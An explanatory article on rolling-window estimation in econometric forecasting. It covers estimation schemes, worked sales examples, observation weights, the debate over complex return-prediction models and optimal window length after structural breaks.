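# Rolling-window estimation in forecasting: how window length shapes forecasts and why their accuracy can be erratic

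## What a rolling window is and why forecasters use one

Rolling-window estimation fits a forecasting model to recent data only. The forecaster picks a window length W, estimates the model from the latest W observations and makes a forecast. When the next observation arrives, the forecaster adds it to the sample, drops the oldest one and estimates the model again. Economists forecast inflation, output and exchange rates this way, and banks use the method to estimate how much they could lose on their trading positions.

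The procedure is simple enough to run in a spreadsheet, but choosing the window length W is difficult. In *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014) ask whether someone forecasting inflation in 2018 should use the last 30 years of data or the last 10. They note that forecast accuracy is often quite sensitive to this choice.

### Three estimation schemes

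Most forecasting models contain parameters, which are numbers the forecaster has to estimate from past data. The simplest model has one parameter, a constant mean, and treats each outcome as that mean plus random noise. Its forecast is the average of the past observations the forecaster chooses to include. *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability* (West and McCracken, 1995) describes three schemes for choosing them, and a short invented example shows how they differ. A shop sells 10, 12, 11, 14, 18, 16, 17 and 15 units in eight successive weeks. Its owner started forecasting after week 3, and it is now the end of week 6, so the sales for weeks 7 and 8 are not yet known.

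Under the fixed scheme, the owner estimates the mean once, from weeks 1 to 3. That mean, (10 + 12 + 11) / 3 = 11, is the forecast for both week 7 and week 8.

The expanding scheme, which econometricians usually call recursive, averages every observation so far. Sales in the first six weeks sum to 81, so the forecast for week 7 is 81 / 6 = 13.5. Actual sales in week 7 are 17, which raises the sum to 98, so the forecast for week 8 is 98 / 7 = 14.

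With W = 3, the rolling scheme averages only the last three weeks, so the forecast for week 7 is (14 + 18 + 16) / 3 = 16. For week 8, the window drops the 14 and adds week 7's value of 17, so the forecast is (18 + 16 + 17) / 3 = 17.

At the end of week 3 the schemes were indistinguishable, since there were only three observations to use and all of them gave 11. They separated as data accumulated. The same holds for a regression, where the forecaster predicts an outcome y from a set of inputs x. The least-squares estimate at date t is

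$$\hat\beta_t = \Big(\sum_s x_s x_s'\Big)^{-1} \sum_s x_s y_s ,$$

and the schemes differ only in the range of the sums. The index s runs from 1 to some fixed date R in the fixed scheme, from 1 to t in the expanding scheme, and from t − W + 1 to t in the rolling scheme.

### Scoring the forecasts

An out-of-sample test scores each forecast on an observation that the forecaster did not use to produce it: weeks 4 to 6 produce the rolling forecast of 16, and the sales of week 7 score it. The usual score is the mean squared forecast error, or MSFE. For P forecasts it is

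$$\text{MSFE} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{t} (y_t - \hat y_t)^2 ,$$

where $y_t$ is the outcome and $\hat y_t$ the forecast. The rolling forecasts miss by 1 and −2, so their MSFE is (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5.

| Scheme | Week 7 forecast (outcome 17) | Week 8 forecast (outcome 15) | Mean error | MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 11 | 11 | +5 | 26 |
| Expanding | 13.5 | 14 | +2.25 | 6.625 |
| Rolling, W = 3 | 16 | 17 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

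Two forecasts are far too few to rank the methods, and the expanding forecast was closer in week 8. But the table shows the two kinds of error that a forecaster has to balance when choosing a window.

Bias is the average error a forecaster would make over many repetitions of the same forecast, each with fresh noise. If mean sales were 11 in the first three weeks and are 16 now, a forecast based on those three weeks will be 5 units too low on average. Squaring the errors removes their sign, so it hides whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, recommend a signed measure of bias, such as the mean error, because a model can be very accurate and still overestimate more often than it underestimates.

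Estimation variance is how much an estimate varies from sample to sample because of noise alone. The rolling average rose from 16 to 17 between the two forecasts, which could have happened even if the true mean had not changed.

A structural break is a lasting change in the parameters of the process. If a rival shop closes after week 3 and mean sales rise permanently from 11 to 16, the sales process has had a structural break. One busy week before a holiday is not a break, because the change is temporary.

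### The case for discarding data, and what it costs

Clark and McCracken (2004), in *Improving Forecast Accuracy by Combining Recursive and Rolling Forecasts*, show that when the parameters of a linear regression are constant, the expected accuracy of a rolling forecast rises with the width of the window, so the best window is the whole sample. The only reason to use a rolling window is therefore the suspicion that old observations come from a process that no longer holds.

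Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Quantitative methods in finance*, collects several good grounds for that suspicion in economics and finance. Many economists believe that inflation has become less responsive to slack in the economy over recent decades. A share's beta, which measures how strongly its price moves with the market, shifts when the company borrows more or changes its line of business. The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, provides a theoretical reason. The coefficients of an estimated relationship depend on people's expectations and on the policy regime, so a new regime brings new coefficients. Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, give two examples of sudden change, the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, each of which altered the distribution of losses in financial markets.

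A shorter window makes the estimate noisier. The variance of a rolling estimate is of order 1/W, so halving the window roughly doubles the variance. If the weekly noise in the shop's sales has a variance of 9, an average over 12 weeks has a variance of 0.75 and an average over three weeks has a variance of 3. The extra variance in the estimate increases the variance of the forecast errors by the same amount.

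Forecasters seem to tolerate more noise when they have more data. Clark and McCracken report that rolling windows are customary in finance, while macroeconomists more often use all the data, although both kinds of series undergo structural change. They suggest this is because financial series are often much longer. Retail forecasting fits the same pattern. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of sales forecasts, reports that most practitioners favour an expanding window, especially when the series are short.

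The benefit of a rolling window also depends on the forecasting method. Hewamalage and colleagues observe that dropping the oldest data makes no difference to a method that already gives the distant past very little weight. Exponential smoothing is one example, since its weights shrink by a constant factor with each step back in time. They expect more benefit for machine-learning models that predict from a few recent values and have no other information about when an observation occurred.

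### A nonparametric estimator in disguise

A rolling regression looks like ordinary regression on a shorter sample. It also embodies an assumption about how parameters change, and Vansteenberghe brings this out by asking why one cannot simply let the coefficients move. Take a regression with one input and give every period its own intercept and slope:

$$y_t = a_t + b_t x_t + e_t .$$

There are now 2T coefficients to estimate from T observations. The forecaster can set every noise term $e_t$ to zero and fit the data perfectly, hold the coefficients constant and attribute all remaining variation to noise, or choose anything in between. The forecaster cannot tell from the data which choice is right, and more data would not help, because each new observation adds two more unknown coefficients. The forecaster therefore has to impose some restriction that does not come from the data.

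Rolling-window estimation treats the coefficients as constant inside each window but lets them differ from one window to the next. If the window length W equals the sample size T, this is ordinary regression on the full sample. If W equals the number of coefficients, the model fits each window exactly and the estimates absorb all the noise. In the shop's one-parameter model, this happens at W = 1, where the forecast for next week is this week's sales.

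The assumption that the parameters are constant within each window makes sense only as an approximation, in which they change slowly enough to be nearly the same across the last W observations. Because successive windows overlap, a mean that was exactly constant within every window would be constant throughout, and there would be no reason to use a rolling window.

Statisticians call this kind of approximation nonparametric regression. It estimates a curve without assuming its shape, by averaging the observations near each point. A kernel function sets how much weight each nearby observation gets, and the bandwidth sets how far from the point the average extends. Inoue and colleagues write the parameters as an unknown smooth function of time and show that rolling least squares is a "local constant" estimator of that function, with the window length as the bandwidth. *Time-Varying Coefficient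 DAR Model and Stability Measures for Stablecoin Prices* (2023) defines the kernel as one on the interval from −1 to 0 and zero elsewhere, so observations inside the window get equal weight and earlier ones get none.

W therefore has no universally correct value, because the right bandwidth depends on how the unknown curve behaves. *Estimating Time-Varying Parameters of Various Smoothness in Linear Models via Kernel Regression* (Nishi, 2024) shows that the conventional bandwidth is valid only if the parameters move smoothly enough. As a fraction of a sample of T observations, that bandwidth shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/5}$. If the parameters follow a random walk, taking an unpredictable step each period, it should shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/2}$ instead. A series 100 times as long would justify a window about 40 times as long in the smooth case, but only 10 times as long in the random-walk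 case.

The kernel view also clarifies what a rolling regression measures. Cai and Juhl (2023), in *The distribution of rolling regression estimators*, treat it as estimating the coefficient's average over the window, whereas a forecaster wants the coefficient at the end. If mean sales climb steadily from 10 to 16 within the window, the rolling estimate centres on 13 rather than the final value of 16. A regression can misestimate even the average, because observations with large inputs get more weight, which biases the result whenever the coefficient varies with the size of the inputs.

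Cai and Juhl also warn against mistaking fluctuations in a plot of rolling estimates for real change. Researchers commonly draw a band of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the line, which is correct for a single date. A band meant to contain the whole path 95% of the time must be much wider, at 3.499 standard errors on either side in their baseline case with a window covering a tenth of the sample.

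### Other things that go by the name of window

Forecasters use "window" for at least two other quantities, and confusing them with W causes trouble. Suppose an economist has 360 months of inflation data and predicts each month from the three months before it, re-estimating the model on the latest 120 months. The estimation window is W = 120. The three earlier months are lagged inputs, which the fitted model uses to make each forecast, but people in machine learning often call them the window. The evaluation period, over which the economist scores the forecasts, can be up to 240 months long.

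West and McCracken's fixed scheme shows why a model's inputs and its estimation sample need separate names. Consider a model that forecasts next month's value as β times this month's, with β estimated once at 0.5. If this month's value is 4, the forecast is 2, and if next month's value is 3, the forecast for the month after is 1.5. The forecast changes as new data arrive, although the estimate of β stays the same. Many machine-learning systems work similarly. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, forecasters usually refit traditional models each time the forecast date advances, but feed new data into machine-learning models and retrain them only occasionally.

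The phrase "rolling window" can be misleading. *The cost of ensembling* uses the heading "Rolling window evaluation" for a procedure in which the forecast date moves forward step by step and the estimation sample expands.

### Window lengths by convention

Forecasters often choose W out of habit. Inoue and colleagues say that forecasters set it arbitrarily or from past experience, and Cai and Juhl find that researchers often choose a round period such as a decade. Ten years is common in macroeconomics. Inoue and colleagues cite James Stock and Mark Watson's work on inflation, which uses ten years of quarterly observations, and a study of exchange rates that uses ten years of monthly ones. Both windows cover ten years, but the first holds 40 observations and the second 120, and estimation variance depends on the number of observations.

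Li and colleagues cite studies that use 250 or 500 trading days, about one or two years, to forecast and check risk measures, while work on choosing investment portfolios uses five or ten years. Regulation has helped to set the shorter lengths. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires at least one year of history for a bank's value-at-risk, the loss that its portfolio should exceed only 1% of the time. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank capital, uses expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, and takes the most recent 12 months as the current observation period. The worst 2.5% of 250 trading days is only about six days, which is little evidence about extreme losses.

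The Basel rules address both sides of the problem. If prices suddenly become much more volatile, a supervisor may make a bank shorten its observation period, though not below six months. Because a calm year contains few large losses, the bank must also calibrate its figure to the worst 12-month period in a record reaching back at least to 2007.

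## How a window length becomes weights on past observations

The shop owner's rolling forecast for week 7 was the average of 14, 18 and 16. It is also a weighted sum of every week's sales so far, with a weight of one third on each of the last three weeks and zero on the three before them. Many forecasts take this form:

$$\hat y = \sum_{j \ge 1} w_j\, y_{(j)}$$

Here $y_{(j)}$ is the outcome at lag j, or j periods before the forecast date, and $w_j$ is its observation weight. Writing forecasts this way lets us compare seemingly unrelated methods by the different weights they put on past outcomes.

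A rolling mean with window length W gives a weight of 1/W to each of lags 1 to W and zero to everything older. Lengthening the window by one observation brings in an older outcome and reduces every other weight from 1/W to 1/(W + 1).

The average age of the data is the average lag, with each lag counted according to its weight. For a rolling mean it is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + W}{W} = \frac{W+1}{2} ,$$

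so the three-week average uses data that are two weeks old on average, and a window of 120 months uses data that are 60.5 months old. An economist choosing between 30 and 10 years of inflation data is choosing between an average age of about 15 years and one of about five. In an expanding window, the average age grows by half a period with every new observation.

Average age also determines how far a forecast falls behind a steady trend. If mean sales rise by b units a week, the mean at lag j is jb units below the mean at the forecast date. A forecast whose weights sum to one is therefore too low, on average, by b times the average age. When b is 1, a three-week average is 2 units too low and a 12-week average is 6.5 units too low.

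### Exponential smoothing

In a rolling mean, an observation keeps its full weight until it leaves the window and then loses all of it at once. Exponential smoothing replaces this cliff with a slope. The forecaster picks a factor γ between 0 and 1, and each step into the past multiplies the weight by γ:

$$w_j = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{\,j-1}$$

The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights sum to one. The forecaster does not need to keep the old data, because the new forecast is γ times the previous forecast plus (1 − γ) times the latest outcome. If γ is 0.5, the last forecast was 16 and actual sales were 17, the next forecast is 16.5.

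The average age of the data under exponential smoothing is 1/(1 − γ). Setting this equal to (W + 1)/2 gives the γ that corresponds to a window of length W:

$$\gamma = \frac{W-1}{W+1}$$

A three-week window corresponds to γ = 0.5, and a ten-week window to γ = 9/11, or about 0.82.

When exponential smoothing and a rolling mean have the same average age, their forecasts lag a steady trend by the same amount and have the same variance from noise. If the outcomes contain independent noise with variance σ², the variance of the forecast is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. For the rolling mean, that sum is 1/W. For exponential smoothing, it is (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which equals 1/W when γ = (W − 1)/(W + 1), the value that matches the average ages.

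Exponential smoothing and the rolling mean respond differently when the mean of the series jumps to a new level. With W = 10 and γ = 9/11, exponential smoothing puts 45% of its weight on the latest three observations, and the rolling mean puts 30%. Three periods after the jump, the exponential smoothing forecast has therefore moved 45% of the way to the new level on average, and the rolling forecast 30%. The rolling mean catches up with exponential smoothing after about eight periods and has adjusted fully after ten, when exponential smoothing still has 13% of its weight on data from before the jump.

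### Why the oldest data can count negatively

Both methods lag behind a trend because they forecast an average of past values. A forecaster who expects a trend can fit a straight line to the window by least squares and extend it one step.

To find the weights, put the forecast date at time zero, so that the observation at lag j sits at time −j. The middle of the window is then at −(W + 1)/2, and the fitted line passes through the average outcome at that point. To reach the forecast date it has to run forward by (W + 1)/2 periods, so

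$$\hat y = \bar y + \frac{W+1}{2}\,\hat b , \qquad \hat b = \frac{12}{W(W^2-1)} \sum_{j=1}^{W} \Big(\frac{W+1}{2} - j\Big)\, y_{(j)} ,$$

where $\bar y$ is the average outcome and $\hat b$ is the least-squares slope. Collecting the terms that multiply each outcome gives

$$w_j = \frac{1}{W} + \frac{6}{W(W-1)}\Big(\frac{W+1}{2} - j\Big) = \frac{4W+2-6j}{W(W-1)} .$$

The 1/W comes from the average level and the rest from the slope. The slope adds 3/W at lag 1, for a total of 4/W, and subtracts 3/W at lag W, which leaves −2/W. For a window of ten observations, the three methods compare as follows.

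| Lag | Rolling mean | Fitted line | Exponential smoothing, γ = 9/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.182 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.333 | 0.149 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.267 | 0.122 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.133 | 0.081 |
| 6 | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 7 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.055 |
| 8 | 0.100 | −0.067 | 0.045 |
| 9 | 0.100 | −0.133 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 0.100 | −0.200 | 0.030 |
| 11 and older | 0 | 0 | 0.134 |

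The fitted line gives negative weights to roughly the oldest third of the window. A higher value at the old end raises the line's average level but also tilts the line downwards. At the forecast date, the tilt lowers the forecast by more than the higher level raises it.

A line fitted to the shop's sales of 14, 18 and 16 in weeks 4 to 6 has an average of 16 and a slope of 1, so the forecast for week 7 is 18. If sales in week 4 had been 17 instead of 14, the average would have risen to 17, but the slope would have fallen to −0.5 and the forecast to 16.

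The documentation of macroforecast, a forecasting software package, describes a negative weight as using an observation "by contrast", and large negative weights as a sign that a forecast is extrapolating. Here the negative weights cancel the lag. The average age of the data, with negative weights counted as negative, is exactly zero, so the forecast does not fall behind a steady trend. But the forecast is noisier, because the squared weights sum to (4W + 2)/(W(W − 1)), which is 0.47 for a ten-period window, compared with 0.10 for the rolling mean.

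### Regression weights depend on resemblance

A fitted line is a regression in which the only input besides the constant is the date. Other regressions have weights too. The forecast multiplies today's inputs x by the estimated coefficients, and substituting the least-squares formula gives

$$\hat y = x'\hat\beta = \sum_{s} \underbrace{x'(X'X)^{-1}x_s}_{w_s}\; y_s ,$$

where X contains the inputs for every period in the window, one row per period. The weight on an outcome depends on today's inputs, the inputs at the time of that outcome, and how the inputs varied over the window. It does not depend on the outcomes themselves.

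With a constant and one other input, the formula becomes

$$w_s = \frac{1}{W} + \frac{(x-\bar x)(x_s-\bar x)}{\sum_r (x_r-\bar x)^2} .$$

Each period's weight starts at 1/W, as in the rolling mean. If today's input is above its average, periods in which the input was also above average get more than 1/W, and the others get less.

Suppose the shop owner uses a six-week window to forecast week 7 and is considering two inputs. One is the length of her mailing list, in hundreds of names, which changes slowly. The other is the number of advertisements she has booked for the week, which goes up and down. Both inputs take the values 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 over the six weeks, but in different orders, and both are 4 for week 7. This isolates the effect of timing.

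| Lag | Sales | Mailing list | Weight | Advertisements | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 0.417 | 3 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 18 | 4 | 0.417 | 2 | −0.083 |
| 3 | 14 | 3 | 0.167 | 4 | 0.417 |
| 4 | 11 | 3 | 0.167 | 3 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 12 | 2 | −0.083 | 2 | −0.083 |
| 6 | 10 | 2 | −0.083 | 4 | 0.417 |

With the mailing list as the input, the forecast is 16.5, and the weights fall steadily with lag, much as they do for a fitted line. With advertisements as the input, the forecast is 12, and the weights have no relation to lag. The oldest week counts as much as any other because it also had four advertisements. The mailing list has only grown during these six weeks, so the weeks that resemble the present are the latest ones. Over many years the list might shrink and grow again, and some old weeks would then resemble the present too.

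Least squares would give a week with six advertisements more weight than a week with exactly four, because six is further from the average in the same direction. "Resemblance" therefore describes only loosely what least squares measures here.

The weights also depend on whether the regression includes a constant. With a constant, they sum to 1, so if every past outcome were 10, the forecast would be 10. If the owner drops the constant and keeps the mailing list, the weights become 0.276 at lags 1 and 2, 0.207 at lags 3 and 4, and 0.138 at lags 5 and 6. These weights are all positive and still decline with lag, but they sum to 1.24, so six weeks of sales at 10 would produce a forecast of 12.4.

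### Machine-learning forecasts as weights on the past

*Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts* (Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber, 2024) extends this way of reading a forecast to machine learning. It explains a prediction by adding up the contributions of past outcomes, rather than those of the predictors as analysts usually do. The weight on each outcome measures how closely its period resembles the present one. The paper recommends this method for problems with many predictors and little training data, such as macroeconomic forecasting, where a few hundred dates are easier to inspect than thousands of coefficients. The Austrian central bank published the 2025 edition, which applies the method to forecasts of inflation, GDP growth and recession risk after the pandemic.

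The approach covers most common methods. *LGB+* (2026), a study of macroeconomic forecasting, lists least squares and gradient boosting among them. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The study tests a hybrid of trees and linear regression, and splits each observation's weight into a linear part and a tree part. Unlike in least squares, the weights in boosted trees also depend on past outcomes, because those outcomes help determine where the trees split.

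The window length limits all of these methods, because an observation outside the window gets zero weight however closely it resembles the present.

### Twelve thousand predictors and twelve months of data

A dispute in finance concerns this limit. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) argue that simple models severely understate how predictable stock returns are, and that models with more parameters than observations do better. In their most striking example, they forecast the monthly return of the US stock market from a rolling window of only 12 months.

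In the lecture slides *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly (2025) describes the model, which uses data from 1926 to 2020 on 15 predictors, including interest rates, inflation, the dividend-price ratio and the previous month's market return. The model combines these predictors at random and passes each combination through a wave function to create up to 12,000 new predictors, called random Fourier features. A regression on these features then forecasts the next month's return. According to Kelly, the window is short because this allows an extreme ratio of parameters to observations with little computation and demonstrates that complexity can help in "shockingly small samples".

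With 12,000 coefficients and 12 observations, infinitely many solutions fit the data perfectly. "Ridgeless" regression picks the one with the smallest coefficients. Ridge regression penalises large coefficients, which shrinks them further but means the fit is no longer perfect.

The researchers took a larger position in the market when the forecast was larger. Kelly reports an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 for the most complex models. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its standard deviation. The strategy also had a positive alpha, which is the return left after accounting for its exposure to the market. The alpha's t-statistic was 2.9, and values above about 2 conventionally count as statistically significant.

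By August 2025 at least six papers had challenged the findings, according to Brown (2025), in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*. The critique that bears most directly on window length comes from Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, who worked out the weights. When there are more predictors than observations, X′X has no inverse, and the ridgeless weights are instead

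$$w' = z'Z'(ZZ')^{-1} ,$$

where z holds today's features and Z holds those of the 12 months in the window. These are the coefficients from a regression of today's features on the features of each earlier month, so a month that resembles today tends to get a larger weight.

With thousands of random Fourier features, the resemblance between two months is approximately exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between their values of the original 15 predictors. The resemblance is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5, 0.14 at a distance of 1, and almost zero at a distance of 2. This function is a kernel, like the one that describes a rolling window, but it measures closeness in predictor values rather than in time.

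Most of the predictors move slowly, so in a 12-month window the most recent months also tend to have predictor values closest to today's. For example, the month with the nearest dividend-price ratio is very likely last month. Nagel computed the weights from the original study's replication data and found that, on average, the latest return gets the largest weight and earlier returns get smaller weights. The forecast is therefore close to an average of the past year's returns that gives more weight to recent months. A strategy based on it buys more after the market has risen, which investors call momentum.

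The weights also shrink when the predictors are volatile, because volatility pushes the predictor values of all the months further apart, and the strategy then takes smaller positions. The original study found that the strategy reduced its holdings before recessions and interpreted this as learning. Nagel attributes the reduction to the rise in predictor volatility around those dates.

He then built a strategy that uses no regression. It weights the past 12 monthly returns from 12/78 for the most recent down to 1/78 for the oldest, and divides the weighted average by the average variance of the predictors. The average age of the data under these weights is 4.7 months, compared with 6.5 for a plain 12-month average.

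### Testing whether the model learned from its window

A close match between two sets of weights does not show whether the complex model found a real pattern that happened to take the form of momentum. Nagel ran two experiments to find out.

In one, he added an artificial component that made the market's returns tend to reverse, so that momentum would lose money. A model that learned from its training data should have stopped following momentum. In the other, he left the returns unchanged and rebuilt the predictors, choosing the sign of each monthly shock at random, with equal odds. This destroyed much of the information in the predictors but preserved their slow movement and changes in volatility. A model that relied on that information should have done much worse.

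| t-statistic of alpha | Actual data | Returns that reverse | Rebuilt predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex model | 2.42 | −1.84 | 2.16 |
| Nagel's simple strategy | 3.68 | −4.10 | 3.68 |
| Complex model, after controlling for the simple strategy | 0.95 | −0.63 | 0.81 |

When returns reversed, the complex model kept buying after rises and lost money. With the rebuilt predictors, it did almost as well as before. On the actual data, controlling for the simple strategy removed about two thirds of the complex model's alpha, and the rest was not significant.

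In the experiment with reversing returns, the weights stayed much the same when the returns changed because the weights in any least-squares regression depend only on its inputs. A regression can still learn about reversals if its window contains many rises and falls in the market and the returns that followed them. Twelve months contain too few. The losses are better evidence of this than the unchanged weights, although the loss was just short of conventional significance.

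Nagel acknowledges that the experiment with rebuilt predictors cannot rule out that the model extracted something useful from the predictors' volatility, because the rebuilt predictors preserve it. Kelly and Malamud had run a similar test using artificial predictors with constant volatility, and the strategy no longer performed well. Nagel replies that this failure is to be expected, because constant volatility removes the mechanism that shrinks positions in turbulent periods.

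### The missing constant and the authors' reply

The original regression had no constant. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) added one in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* and compared the results with a plain 12-month average of returns. Over 1931–2020, the ridgeless strategy's returns had a correlation of 0.86 with those of a strategy based on the plain average. With the penalty that worked best in the original study, the correlation was 0.97. Neither version had a significant alpha after controlling for the plain average.

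The weight formula explains why a penalty has this effect. With one input and a penalty λ, the weight becomes

$$w_s = \frac{1}{W} + \frac{(x-\bar x)(x_s-\bar x)}{\lambda + \sum_r (x_r-\bar x)^2} .$$

As the penalty λ grows, the weights depend less on resemblance, and each observation's weight approaches 1/W. When Guo and colleagues used the data to choose the penalty, they got the largest available value in 48% of months.

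Without a constant, the match is much looser. The ridgeless version's correlation with the plain average was 0.38, and the remaining alpha had a t-statistic of 1.88, close to the usual threshold for significance. Guo and colleagues argue that the features were acting as a substitute for the missing constant, because feature values hardly change within 12 months. When the researchers subtracted each feature's average to prevent this, the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.40 to 0.18.

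They also ran a test that does not depend on a benchmark strategy. They replaced each window's predictors with those from a randomly chosen stretch of history, so the model matched returns to predictors from the wrong years. The Sharpe ratio from the real predictors was at the 33rd percentile of the Sharpe ratios from the misplaced ones.

A flat average and a declining one are hard to tell apart by their returns. After controlling for the flat 12-month average, Guo and colleagues found no significant alpha in Nagel's strategy either. The flat average had a significant alpha in 1931–1974 (t = 3.0) but not in 1975–2020 (t = 0.9).

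Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, respond that the challenges "ultimately have little bearing" on the original theory or findings. According to Guo and colleagues, Kelly and Malamud object that Nagel's benchmark summarises the complex model's behaviour after the fact and is not a strategy that investors already used. They also consider the volatility of the predictions a better explanation of the results than momentum. The hindsight objection matters for judging whether the model was useful to an investor who did not know the simple rule, but it does not affect Nagel's account of how the forecasts arise, which follows from the weights. The plain 12-month average is also a standard benchmark that nobody had to derive from the model.

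On the 12-month window, the critics have the stronger case, because the forecasts are largely averages of recent returns and the evidence that the predictors added anything is weak. This does not settle whether complex models can forecast returns in general. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, derives conditions under which regressions on random features beat a forecast of zero. If the penalty is below a certain level, they cannot beat it, however strong the signal is. They also need a stronger signal if the relationship between predictors and returns changes after training.

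Nagel himself sees good reasons to use many predictors when the sample is long enough. With decades of data, the same method would average the returns that followed similar conditions in the distant past. He points to a related model by Didisheim, Ke, Kelly and Malamud that forecasts individual stocks from their characteristics. It performed substantially better with a 360-month window than with a 12-month one. He interprets this as a sign that the longer window let the model find meaningful patterns.

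## How window length trades bias against variance when the process changes

The window length that best balances bias against estimation variance depends on how the process has changed. For a few simple kinds of change, a forecaster who knew the size and timing of the change could calculate the best length exactly. In practice nobody knows both, but the calculations show which features of a series make a long window better and how much accuracy a forecaster loses by choosing the wrong length.

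### One break in the mean

Suppose each outcome is a mean plus independent noise with standard deviation σ, and the mean shifted once, n observations ago. The break size λ is the shift divided by σ. In the shop, mean sales rose from 11 to 16 three weeks ago, when the rival closed, so n = 3. The noise variance is 9, so σ = 3 and λ = 5/3.

A rolling mean with W no greater than n uses only data from after the break. It has no bias, and its variance is σ²/W. A longer window also takes in W − n observations from before the break. They make up a share (W − n)/W of the window and miss the current mean by λσ on average, so the forecast has a bias of λσ(W − n)/W. Squaring the bias, adding the variance and dividing by σ² gives the excess MSFE, which is the part of the MSFE above the unavoidable noise in the outcome:

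$$\text{excess MSFE} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{W} & \text{if } W \le n, \\[2ex] \lambda^2\left(\dfrac{W-n}{W}\right)^2 + \dfrac{1}{W} & \text{if } W > n. \end{cases}$$

*Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2010) splits the forecast error the same way, into future noise, bias and estimation uncertainty. A fall in the mean worsens the forecast as much as a rise of the same size, because λ appears in the formula only as λ².

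To find the best window, write u for 1/W. For windows longer than n, the excess MSFE is λ²(1 − nu)² + u, which is a parabola in u. It reaches its lowest point where 1 − nu = 1/(2nλ²). The left side is the share of the window that predates the break, so the best share of old data is 1/(2nλ²), and the best window is

$$W^* = \frac{n}{1 - \dfrac{1}{2n\lambda^2}} .$$

At this window the excess MSFE is 1/n − 1/(4n²λ²), compared with 1/n for a window that starts exactly at the break.

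If the break is small or very recent, the parabola's lowest point lies beyond the available data, and the forecaster should use the whole sample. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, give the condition. With T observations in total, the whole sample is best when

$$\lambda^2 \le \frac{T}{2n(T-n)} .$$

With 100 observations, a forecaster should therefore ignore a break that happened five observations ago if λ is below about 0.32. If the break happened 20 observations ago, the threshold falls to about 0.18.

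For the shop, the formula gives a best window of 3.2 weeks, so the owner was right to use three weeks. The shop's break was large. The table uses a smaller one, with λ = 0.5 and 100 observations in total.

| Window length W | Excess MSFE, n = 5 | Excess MSFE, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 8 | 0.160 | 0.125 |
| 12 | 0.168 | 0.083 |
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.050 |
| 22 | 0.195 | 0.048 |
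| 60 | 0.227 | 0.128 |
| 100 | 0.236 | 0.170 |

Five observations after the break, the best window is about 8 observations, with an excess MSFE of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for post-break data alone and 0.24 for the full sample. Twenty observations after the break, the best window is about 22, but it hardly improves on using only the 20 post-break observations. The full sample's excess MSFE has also fallen, because a smaller share of the sample predates the break, but it is now much higher than that of either shorter window.

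The noise in the outcome adds 1 to every figure in the table, so when n is 5, moving from the full sample to the best window lowers the total MSFE from 1.24 to 1.16, or by about 6%. For a break four times as large, Pesaran and colleagues report a 74% reduction, and post-break data alone do practically as well as the best window. A short window therefore helps most after a large break, when the exact number of old observations it includes matters least.

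### Why a few old observations help

A forecast from post-break data alone is unbiased, but adding older data can improve it because a small bias becomes tiny when squared. If one pre-break observation is added to the five post-break ones, it misses the current mean by 0.5σ but makes up only a sixth of the window. The resulting bias is 0.083σ, which adds 0.007 to the excess MSFE, while the variance term falls by 0.033, from 1/5 to 1/6.

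The next old observations help less. The second adds 0.013 to the squared bias and removes 0.024 from the variance, the third adds 0.015 and removes 0.018, and the fourth adds slightly more than it removes. In general, the first old observation is worth including if λ² is less than (n + 1)/n, which is roughly when the break is smaller than one standard deviation of the noise.

The best number of old observations is W* − n, which works out as

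$$\frac{1}{2\lambda^2 - 1/n} .$$

For λ = 0.5, this is 3.3 when n is 5 and 2.2 when n is 20, and it approaches 2 as n grows. It rises steeply as the break gets smaller. When n is 5, the best window is 13 observations for λ = 0.4, 27 for λ = 0.35 and the full 100 for λ = 0.32.

Five observations are too few to tell these cases apart, because their average has a standard error of 0.45σ, about as large as the breaks themselves. Pesaran and Pick point out that a forecaster needs to know the size of a break soon after it happens, when it cannot be estimated well, and that the size may no longer matter much by the time there are enough data for a good estimate. The penalty for a wrong guess is moderate here. If λ is really 0.32 and the forecaster uses eight observations instead of 100, the excess MSFE is 0.14 instead of 0.10.

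A rolling window also uses old data inefficiently. The bias depends on the total weight on observations from before the break, however many of them share it. A window of eight puts all of that weight on the three observations just before the break, whereas spreading it over all 95 old observations would average out more of their noise. Pesaran and colleagues show that, when the forecaster knows the break's date and size, the best weighting gives one weight to every observation before the break and a larger one to every observation after it. In the example with n = 5, this weighting gives the old data 43% of the weight in total and reduces the excess MSFE from 0.16 to 0.11.

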